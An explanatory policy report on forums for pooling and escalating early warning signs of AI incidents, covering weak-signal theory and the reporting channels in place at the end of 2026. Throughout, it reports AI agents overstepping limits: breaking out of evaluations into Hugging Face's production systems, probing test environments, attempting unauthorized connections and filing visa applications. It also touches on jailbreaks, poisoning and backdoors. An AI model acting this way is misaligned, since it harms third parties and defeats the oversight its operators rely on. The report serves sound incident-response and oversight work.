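# Forums for Pooling and Escalating Early Warning Signs of AI Incidents

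## What such a forum does and why it is proposed for AI

A forum for early warning signs is a standing body whose fixed members share their observations about a hazard, interpret them together, and pass the serious ones to someone with the power to act. As of the end of 2026, no known body does all of this for AI. Some parts of such a forum are already operating, while others exist only as proposals.

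People propose such a forum because evidence about AI systems is scattered across organisations. Suppose a developer finds in its test logs that an AI agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer by itself) opened outside connections that nobody had asked for. In the same week, a software hosting company blocks a burst of strange logins, and an outside evaluator notices that the same model keeps probing the limits of its test environment. The developer suspects a bug, the hosting company suspects ordinary criminals, and the evaluator records the behaviour as a quirk. Each conclusion is reasonable given what that organisation knows. Someone would have to compare the three sets of records to see the more worrying explanation, and nobody is responsible for doing that.

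A real incident came close to this in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but OpenAI took several days to realize that its own agents were responsible, as Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recounted in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026).

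A weak signal is an observation that may point to a serious problem but proves little on its own. For example, the AI company Cohere reported that a Qwen model, developed in China, had tried during testing to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited the case in a letter of November 18 and noted that it does not establish deliberate malicious behaviour.

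A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. Cohere's case fits here too, because the company said the attempt failed for want of an internet connection in the test environment. There is no conflict in that: "weak signal" grades a piece of evidence and "near miss" describes an event. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. (Legal definitions are narrower.)

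Escalation means passing a signal to a person or body with authority to act on it. A modest example is the letter that two senators sent, on their own initiative, to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House Super Intelligence Task Force. The letter brought together Cohere's report, newly found flaws in the widely used programming language PHP, and data breaches at Japanese companies.

### Ansoff and Turner

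The idea of acting on early warning signs is much older than current concern about AI. The management scholar Igor Ansoff brought it into business planning after the oil embargo of the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems, though commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of them. Better forecasting was therefore not an obvious cure. Ansoff wanted managers to start responding while the information was still vague, expecting it to become clearer with time. In *Strategic issue management* (1980), he compared periodic planning with a system that responds to signals in "real time".

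Researchers have since had trouble agreeing on what a weak signal is. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found 68 descriptions, the most common of which appeared only five times. They define a signal's weakness by how far it is from what the person receiving it already knows and believes. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who dismissed the first iPhone as too expensive because he did not know about the subscription model that would pay for it.

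This definition is the most useful one for a forum because it makes a signal's weakness depend on who reads it. A log entry that means nothing to a bank may alarm the developer whose model produced it. If that is right, showing a signal to more kinds of people can strengthen it without any new evidence. Scanning alone does not achieve this. According to *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023), many organizations already scan for weak signals, but most of them dismiss what they find as anomalies, chiefly because they are poor at amplifying it.

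The sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters through the public inquiries that followed them. His 1976 paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined the inquiries into three disasters, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the work. The review article *Barry Turner* draws on the original texts to set out the stages he described. People begin with accepted beliefs about a hazard and take precautions that match them. During an "incubation period", which sometimes lasts several years, events at odds with those beliefs accumulate, and nobody notices or understands them. A precipitating event then reveals them, the disaster begins, and rescue follows. In the final stage, which includes the inquiry's recommendations, people revise their beliefs.

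Turner listed reasons why the incubating events go unnoticed. People hold rigid beliefs, disregard complaints from outsiders, and are reluctant to fear the worst. A "decoy" problem can draw attention away from a larger one. Information gets lost in complex situations, and precautions go out of date. He also observed that powerful organizations get to specify which hazards count. This is directly relevant to AI, where the companies that build the systems also know the most about them.

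Turner's central question was what stops people from acquiring and using warnings in time. Hopkins, quoted in Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, condensed the answers to five: nobody has the information; somebody notes it without appreciating it; nobody assembles it correctly; bad news does not reach senior managers; or the information does not fit the existing categories. A forum is a remedy for information that is poorly assembled or does not reach senior managers. It may also help with information that fits no existing category and with fragments that one member undervalues. It does not help with a danger that no member has observed, and its advocates should not promise otherwise. A fair specification for such a forum is Turner's line, quoted in Tombs (1990), that the information has to reach people who can act on it, at the right time and in a form they can use.

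### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI incidents tend to conflate several ways of passing on information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the best attempt to distinguish them. The Forum is an industry body of six large developers and technology companies, and its brief, published on May 12, compares the three activities as follows.

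| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
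| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Reporting starts when an event meets set criteria, and is normally required by a law, regulation or agreement. Near misses, false positives and other precursors often don't meet those criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. It wants clear pathways for both sharing and reporting.

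Such a forum combines information sharing with incident reporting. It collects precursors that no law requires anyone to report, pools them, and sends those that turn out to matter to an authority. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with one another under a voluntary agreement, but the organization does not fill this combined role. At a May 14 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

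In the same brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that if taking part in a sharing forum exposes companies to reporting requirements, they "will rationally limit what they share". Its own members would carry those reporting duties, but the point about incentives holds regardless. An escalation path makes the forum useful, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to withhold the company's near misses. Any workable design has to protect members who disclose problems while still passing their warnings outside the forum, and it is not obvious that a design can fully do both.

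The brief also stresses that receiving reports is not enough and that someone must be able to act on them. Without people to handle the reports, warnings that already go unread elsewhere would go unread in the forum too.

### Easterly's proposal

The most concrete proposal for AI so far comes from Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025 after a career in counterterrorism and cyberdefence. In the article the Oman Observer carried on August 25, 2026, she called for an early-warning mechanism built around an "AI risks council" that the federal government would convene weekly.

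Technical leaders from the American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would meet with the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. They would cover proprietary models and open-weight ones (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), as well as intelligence about what developers in China and other countries can do. The council would then have to identify the most dangerous plausible interpretation of these signals and say what the government should do now if it were true.

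Each meeting would produce a classified assessment that sets out the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happens next. That official could order additional government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president.

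Easterly thinks none of this needs a new agency or statute. Her precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA, under her leadership, brought technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials together to share threat information and plan defences. She calls it imperfect and hard, and says it lacked the "cadence and consequence" that AI now requires. Her evidence that fierce competitors will cooperate when government convenes them is her own account of a programme she ran, so it should be treated with some caution. Still, she has relevant experience, which few others who write on the subject have.

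Easterly's proposed council would seat developers and officials, which would have excluded Hugging Face, the company that contained the intrusion she describes. A classified assessment would be hard to share with a hospital or bank that needs the warning. Easterly also does not say what would protect a company that reports a problem with its own model, or what members would hear back.

Others call for the same flow of information but don't specify a body to manage it. In July, the think tank CNAS (2026) called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", suggested that the visible cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg", and listed greater information flows as one of four priorities for policymakers. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a panel in Washington in December urged closer cooperation between AI developers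 and the operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators are also missing from Easterly's council.

### The hindsight objection

Easterly supports her case with three disasters that were preceded by warnings. An FBI memo flagged people of interest at Arizona flight schools before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings in cold weather, and analysts predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. People remember these warnings because disasters followed, and nobody keeps a comparable list of warnings that came to nothing.

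The accident theorist Charles Perrow, in a passage reproduced in *Barry Turner*, pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Without the systems that did not fail, investigators cannot tell how often a given warning sign precedes a disaster. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight.

Cevolini (2016) takes the objection further in *The strongness of weak signals*, arguing that it is reasonable to worry about a weak signal only if one already knows that a strong change will follow, which only an observer who knows the outcome can know. On this view, the instruction to "attend to the weak signals that matter" gives people no guidance while they could still act on it.

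Three outages within about a week in November 2026 offer a test case for such a forum: Microsoft's email went down, a fault halted US air travel, and a software problem hit banking services at JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, passed on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that brand-new AI running on outdated systems could be the cause. The day before, transportation secretary Sean Duffy had said there was "no possible way" that the aviation regulator's AI planning platform played a role, and investigators had traced the ground stop to a router upgrade at a remote radio site in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade of its own, and JPMorgan said it had no evidence of a cyber cause, Freedom Bunker reported. If those accounts hold, the outages only appeared to be connected, but a council whose standing task is to look for the most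 dangerous plausible explanation would still have found one.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that the signs were plain to see, but it weakens the case for pooling less. Part of a forum's work requires no prediction. In the Hugging Face case, one company had the agents and another had the intrusion, and the useful step was to match them. When a signal does need interpretation, the forum can make a quick check, such as calling the people who maintain the router, before deciding whether the signal is strong. Easterly's demand for evidence against each scenario also helps with interpretation.

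The objection does require the forum to record and date every warning before the outcome is known, including warnings that later look foolish. Over some years, such a record would supply the comparison that Perrow found missing. However, Cevolini observes that decision-makers know others may later hold them responsible for a decision not to act. A written warning increases that fear, and a forum could easily start escalating everything to protect its members from blame.

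### The forum's working parts

A forum handles a signal in a sequence of steps, and the signal can be lost at any of them. The hypothetical case of the agent with the unexplained connections can illustrate these steps, though no AI body yet carries out the whole sequence.

An engineer at the developer *observes* the connections and *records* them in a form that others can use, with the time, the model and the task. The developer *shares* the record with the forum, although no law obliges it to. The forum's secretariat is the permanent staff who receive, anonymize and analyze reports between meetings. It *combines* the record with the hosting company's strange logins and the evaluator's note, and finds that the times match. The members *judge* how much the match matters, if at all. If it meets a trigger, meaning a condition that requires escalation, the forum *escalates* it to a person with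 authority over the matter. That person *responds*, perhaps by ordering a test of the model or by deciding in writing to take no action. The forum then *reports back* to the developer, the hosting company and the evaluator on what happened to their reports, because people who never hear back have little reason to send another. The forum also needs to learn the outcome itself so that it can tell its good warnings from its false ones.

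## The channels that carry AI incident information at the end of 2026

Several bodies already carry out some of the steps from noticing a warning sign to responding to it, and others plan to. The important facts about each are who takes part, what they share and how fast, who can act on the result, and whether the channel is operating. The last is especially important to check for AI, because companies and officials have announced more channels than they have opened.

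### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The most established channel among developers is the voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Six firms take part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other frontier developers, such as xAI and the Chinese laboratories, do not take part. Neither do independent evaluators, or companies like Hugging Face that host models or are affected by what the models do.

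According to the Frontier Model Forum, whatever the members share must fall into one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- *Threats* are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
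- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

A developer whose agent had opened unexplained connections could probably report them as a model autonomy issue, but it would first have to conclude on its own that they were more than an ordinary bug. The categories are better suited to findings that one company already understands than to weak signals.

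The agreement also limits recipients to nine listed uses of the information, all tied to safety or security. For instance, they can improve their safeguards, design evaluations, fine-tune a model to close a known safety gap, look for the same weakness in their own systems, or prepare incident response plans. None of the nine uses, as the Frontier Model Forum summarizes them, covers warning a company outside the agreement or alerting an official. These limits are sensible between competitors, but they leave no obvious way to pass a warning outside the group.

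Evidence about how well the arrangement works comes from the organization that runs it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of February 16, 2026, reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose in biology or cybersecurity. The May brief called the first year "promising" and claimed concrete safety improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of reports, how long reports took to reach other members, or a case in which one firm's warning led another to fix something. The Forum's standing page for the programme, *FMF Information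 Sharing*, lists only three publications: the original announcement, the February update and the May brief.

Still, companies in the group can act on a warning quickly. An engineer who receives a working jailbreak from a competitor can test it against her own company's model and repair the safeguard without waiting for anyone's permission. The Frontier Model Forum wants to extend the pilot to other frontier companies first and to explore suitable sharing with governments. Until it does, the channel helps six companies harden their products but offers little to an outside organization in Hugging Face's position.

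### The AI-ISAC and other federal plans for sharing

The US government planned a channel with a wider membership, an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC is a membership body through which an industry shares information about security threats, and sectors like finance, water and healthcare already have them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI version with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber director's office. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology rather than a sector.

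The center would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. This would connect developers with the hospitals and banks that have no seat on Easterly's council. Cybersecurity Dive lists the threats as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. It isn't clear that the center would also handle a different kind of problem, such as an agent that exceeds its limits during a developer's own test.

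The plan has moved slowly. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials were weighing several options and did not want to duplicate private efforts. He also wanted to get the center right so that the industry would not feel a need to build "a separate, parallel group", but by August technology companies were drafting plans for one. His February remarks are the latest direct account of the center's status, and no launch is known to have followed.

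Some of the delay reflects a dispute about whether AI needs its own center. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, argued against one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Banks and hospitals already have ISACs and staff who read their alerts, so a warning sent through those centers would not need a new audience. This argument seems right for distributing warnings but is less convincing for collecting evidence, because developers hold most of the early evidence about how models behave and existing sector ISACs have no particular way to get it from them.

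The name AI-ISAC also causes some confusion because a private body separate from the federal center uses it. That body announced its launch at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, in a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (EIN Presswire, 2025).

Two other federal arrangements serve part of the same purpose. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook on voluntary sharing of AI-related cybersecurity information for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the programme Easterly cites as her precedent. In July 2026, the White House said it would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. This second group has roughly the right members, but its subject is the software flaws that advanced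 AI systems find in other people's products, so a developer could participate fully without ever mentioning what its own agents had been doing.

### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that comes closest to covering agent behaviour directly. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on August 4, 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed a week earlier. Hugging Face had just been through the kind of event the channel is designed for.

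The draft invites a much wider group than the Frontier Model Forum does, including AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Members would have to report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorization, exploits it, or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. The duty extends to certain near misses, which is unusual and valuable. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Operators would therefore have to report even if they believed the agent was in a simulation. That excuse became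 familiar from the summer's incidents, in several of which agents broke out of tests into real systems.

The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

- Members notify affected organizations as soon as possible, and notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours.
- They send SAFE a first, confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
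- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

These are demanding terms for a voluntary body, but a deadline only helps once a member knows it has something to report. A deadline would not have shortened the several days OpenAI took to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. SAFE might have shortened that time by matching the two companies' records, if both had been members.

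Members would also preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the agent's permissions and credentials. SAFE would look for control failures that recur across incidents and recommend remedies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests these could include reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations that other organizations can adopt and verify. SAFE's stated aim is learning, and it would have no enforcement role.

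Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme for reporting safety problems in flight. He compared the software around an agent, which can log everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But SAFE offers no formal safe harbor, meaning a legal promise that a good-faith report will not be used against the reporter in stated ways. It relies instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat intelligence. A week after publication, an executive at Nvidia, one of the companies promoting the idea, said there had been "very little pushback". Security teams are used to sharing information about people who attack them, but writing down that their own company's product attacked someone else is a different request, and company lawyers will probably see it that way.

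The larger difficulty is that the alliance, which would study AI incidents, did not include the developers of the agents behind the summer's best-known ones. It grew from about two dozen founders to more than 120 organizations within roughly a week, with members including BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa. But SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

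Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have contributed software to the alliance, but the list of permitted uses seems to stop them from passing information from the forum to the alliance. The latest accounts of SAFE date from August 2026 and describe a draft open for comment, so its deadlines are not binding.

### MITRE and reports from outsiders

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Anyone can use its public website to report attacks or accidents involving AI systems in use. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted community that receives protected, anonymized data about other incidents. The prospect of membership gives outsiders a reason to contribute.

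More than 15 companies worked with MITRE on the wider project behind the initiative, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Verizon Business and the ISAC for financial services. These organizations see AI fail in ordinary use, and they are mostly absent from the developers' own channel. Microsoft is the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's six firms on the list. The launch announcement mentions no reporting deadlines and doesn't require anyone to act on the information received. It describes a design, so it provides little evidence of how much information the channel carries two years later.

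MITRE's openness to outside reports matters because people outside the large companies often don't know where to send them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that developers often keep several inboxes for different kinds of reports, and that even experienced researchers may not know which to use. As a result, many jailbreaks end up on social media. Recipients also collect different details and use incompatible categories of harm. Reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't help the information reach another developer whose models share the flaw.

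The evaluator in the hypothetical case can therefore send the note to the developer, submit it through MITRE's form or do nothing. The developer's staff are best able to explain the note, but they already suspect a bug.

### Voluntary reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA

The federal government's clearest invitation to report agent behaviour came on October 16, 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. An executive order had recently directed agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. In these documents, SI means ordinary AI and does not imply that a system outperforms people.

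The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight", according to the National Law Review. They define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident, although the risk of one was "reasonably foreseeable or imminent".

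This adds a category that the older vocabulary lacked. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, and there may be no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outside parties or carries out financial transactions without authorization, or moves physical machinery in ways nobody approved.

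An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies count an action as instructed when an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page. They also count the actions of a model as instructed if somebody deliberately built a backdoor into it.

In Cohere's Qwen case, the model attempted to connect to a server in China. The event falls outside the definition if somebody built in that behaviour, but it is probably a control near miss if the model acted without such direction. The log entry would look the same either way, and Cohere's report could not settle the question. The distinction is useful once an investigation is finished, but a forum that used it to decide which reports to accept would reject some of those it most needs. It would do better to accept the observation first and determine the cause later.

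The practices set out an order for sharing information. The operator first tells every party whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach others, and shares timelines and transcripts with their responders. It then meets any legal reporting duties, such as those to CISA. After that, it voluntarily sends AI-specific information about incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, the operator publishes details where appropriate, as early as feasible.

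This is a real channel in that the agencies have named the recipients and asked for near misses. It is also aimed at the right material. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA was thinking especially of unreleased advanced agents with reduced safeguards, which only their developers can normally observe. But neither account mentions a deadline for the voluntary reports, a duty for either office to respond, or any arrangement for telling one developer what another has reported. The agencies say the document is not legal guidance, although the National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat it as a benchmark.

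CISA also runs an older and broader channel, its online form for reporting cyber incidents. On November 9 it added more detailed questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for describing attackers' techniques. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the changes are meant to let analysts compare reports and notice links between incidents that appear unrelated. The agency that pools these reports can therefore also warn likely targets. Most organizations outside the federal government still report voluntarily, since the rule that would require critical infrastructure companies to report was under White House review in mid-November.

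The form's questions concern malware, deception, hacking and insiders. A hosting company that blocked a burst of strange logins would fill it in as the victim of an unknown attacker. The developer, if it reported at all, would send its account of a misbehaving agent to CAISSI and the NSA. Both reports could therefore reach the federal government but end up in different offices. CISA helped write the October practices and may well have a way to match the two reports, but the published accounts do not describe one.

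### NIST's planned community

NIST is working on a slower kind of exchange. In November it published its report on the May 14 workshop. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society attended. Participants found that conventional monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorized actions by agents. They also said investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions. They wanted common report formats and coordinated ways to share information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

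In response, NIST plans an SI Incident Management Community of Interest. Its members would identify new problems, share lessons, run tabletop exercises (discussion-based rehearsals of an emergency) and help shape future guidance. A narrower body, Task Group 8 of the NIST AI Consortium, would bring together organizations that build and evaluate highly capable agents to discuss incident response. MeriTalk described the task group as planned, but ExecutiveGov reported that its members had already commented on the October practices, so it evidently exists in some form.

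The roadmap sets no deadlines, and nothing in it suggests that the community would handle live warnings. The community could still produce an agreed way to describe what an agent did, which a forum badly needs. NIST also intends to revise its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part for harm from misuse or malfunction that involves no intruder.

### The Super Intelligence Force

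The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is the body with the most direct access to the president, but it has no reporting process yet. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who later received the senators' letter about weak signals. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the conservative outlet Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), which reproduced part of the president's announcement.

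The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. Under its charter, it must review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and propose better responses under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the Force's work may continue beyond the 120 days or pass to an agency. This matters to anyone hoping to attach a forum to the Force, because a forum needs a recipient that will still exist next year.

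At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton said the members had agreed on how to carry out the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September and how to keep talking with the developers, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

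Clayton has since called incident reporting a central priority. On October 17 he described a timely and comprehensive process for companies and federal agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses, and said the Force was considering mandatory reports. His example was a set of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing. He said "We immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and patch their systems (MeriTalk, 2026). A senior official can evidently get a developer's attention without a new statute. But somebody had already traced these applications to Anthropic, which is usually the hard part.

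It is not yet clear what kind of channel the Force will recommend. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risks, which suggests a voluntary channel. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and also says the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat". One body can try to do both, but a company with an ambiguous near miss will think first about enforcement. The presence of the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an enforcement agency, is unlikely to reassure it.

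### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three largest absentees from SAFE, are working on their own standards body. OpenAI said so on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By September 28 the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cited the technology publication The Information.

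According to reports in late September, SAFA was expected to launch by early 2027. An aggregator site has since described it as launched, but no announcement from the companies or first-hand reporting has emerged to support this, so SAFA is best treated as a proposal.

The companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that oversees brokers in the United States. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could give warnings some force by demanding explanations from developers. But FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers to join and places FINRA under a government regulator. Three companies cannot create that legal backing on their own. A plan to write standards also doesn't mean that SAFA will collect reports of near misses, so it should not count as a warning channel until its founders say it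 will be one.

### Channels that pool and channels that can act

The table compares the main channels. The speed column lists only published deadlines, and "who can act" means the people who could do something about a warning once it arrived.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | How fast | Who can act | Status at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers and technology companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | No published deadline | Each member, on its own systems | Operating as a pilot |
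| AI-ISAC (federal) | AI companies, government, infrastructure sectors | AI security threats | Not settled | Agencies and operators, by warning and patching | Planned; last direct update February 2026 |
| SAFE | Open to developers, deployers, infrastructure operators, researchers; government observes | Agent security incidents and some near misses | Four business days for the first report | Members; SAFE itself only recommends | Draft |
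| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone may submit; a trusted community receives | Anonymized attacks and accidents | No published deadline | Recipients, on their own systems | Launched October 2024; current volume unclear |
| Reports to CAISSI and the NSA | Organizations that train or evaluate agents | Control incidents and near misses | No deadline known | Federal offices, with no known duty to respond | Voluntary route since October 2026 |
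| NIST community of interest | Government, industry and other stakeholders | Lessons and practices | Not meant for live warnings | NIST, through guidance | Planned |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, in dialogue with developers | AI incidents; details undecided | Undecided | Senior officials and the president | Reporting process under design |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly the body itself, over its members | Proposed |

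The channels built for pooling have no authority over anyone. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can repair their own models, and members of MITRE's community can watch for problems that other members have encountered, but neither group has a named official who must receive and answer a serious warning. As drafted, SAFE would not have one either. The federal bodies are much closer to having that authority, but information mostly goes one way, from a single company to a single office. CISA does compare the reports it receives, though its form is designed for attacks by people.

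The hypothetical agent's developer might tell five competitors or write to CAISSI. The hosting company would go to CISA or its sector's ISAC, and the evaluator would go to the developer or MITRE. Each would have used a sensible channel as intended, but nobody would combine the three records.

Connecting the existing channels might be quicker than building a ninth. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants its sharing to work alongside newer reporting systems, and its members could add a permitted use for passing on serious warnings. SAFE's government observers could take a matter to an official with authority over it, provided the draft is adopted and the frontier developers join. Both changes look small, but they would give confidential exchanges a route to the government, and the Frontier Model Forum expects companies to start withholding information once such a route exists.

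## Who should be a member

A forum can pool only the evidence its members bring, so choosing members should start with what each candidate can see. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that for most types of incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence of a hazard, while other people see the harm. The paper calls this *detection asymmetry*. For example, a developer's logs may show a model helping someone with a dangerous pathogen but won't show what that person did next, while a hospital may treat the patients without ever learning that a model was involved.

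Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents against eight escalation criteria and asked what evidence would have been available at different times. Ten cases can't establish a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. But the pattern fits the Hugging Face break-in.

Their list also includes incidents that developers could not easily detect. Outside security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In another case, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Gomez and colleagues list the agent's operator and underlying model as unidentified, so nobody could ask the developer for logs.

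In the clearest exception, Russian military intelligence (the GRU) funded campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news articles. A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation where AI models would learn from it, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its narratives 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern. Gomez and colleagues write that "even perfect cross-developer visibility would not have detected this pattern," so a forum made up only of developers would miss such a campaign.

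### What each group can see

The table provisionally lists the possible members. Published evidence supports parts of it, and the rest is based on which systems each group runs.

| Possible member | What it sees that others mostly cannot | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Training and test logs, unreleased models, an agent's full record of actions | Effects on other people's systems |
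| Open-weight developers | Training data and tests before release | Most use after download |
| Cloud and hosting providers | Odd traffic, logins and computing use across many customers | The task an agent was given |
| Deployers in finance, health and energy | What an agent did to payments, patient records or equipment | Whether other organizations saw the same thing |
| Outside evaluators | How models from rival developers behave in the same test | Behaviour in ordinary use |
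| Companies harmed by agents | The intrusion, in logs that the agent did not write | Whose agent it was |
| Independent researchers | Flaws that nobody commissioned them to find | Developers' internal records |
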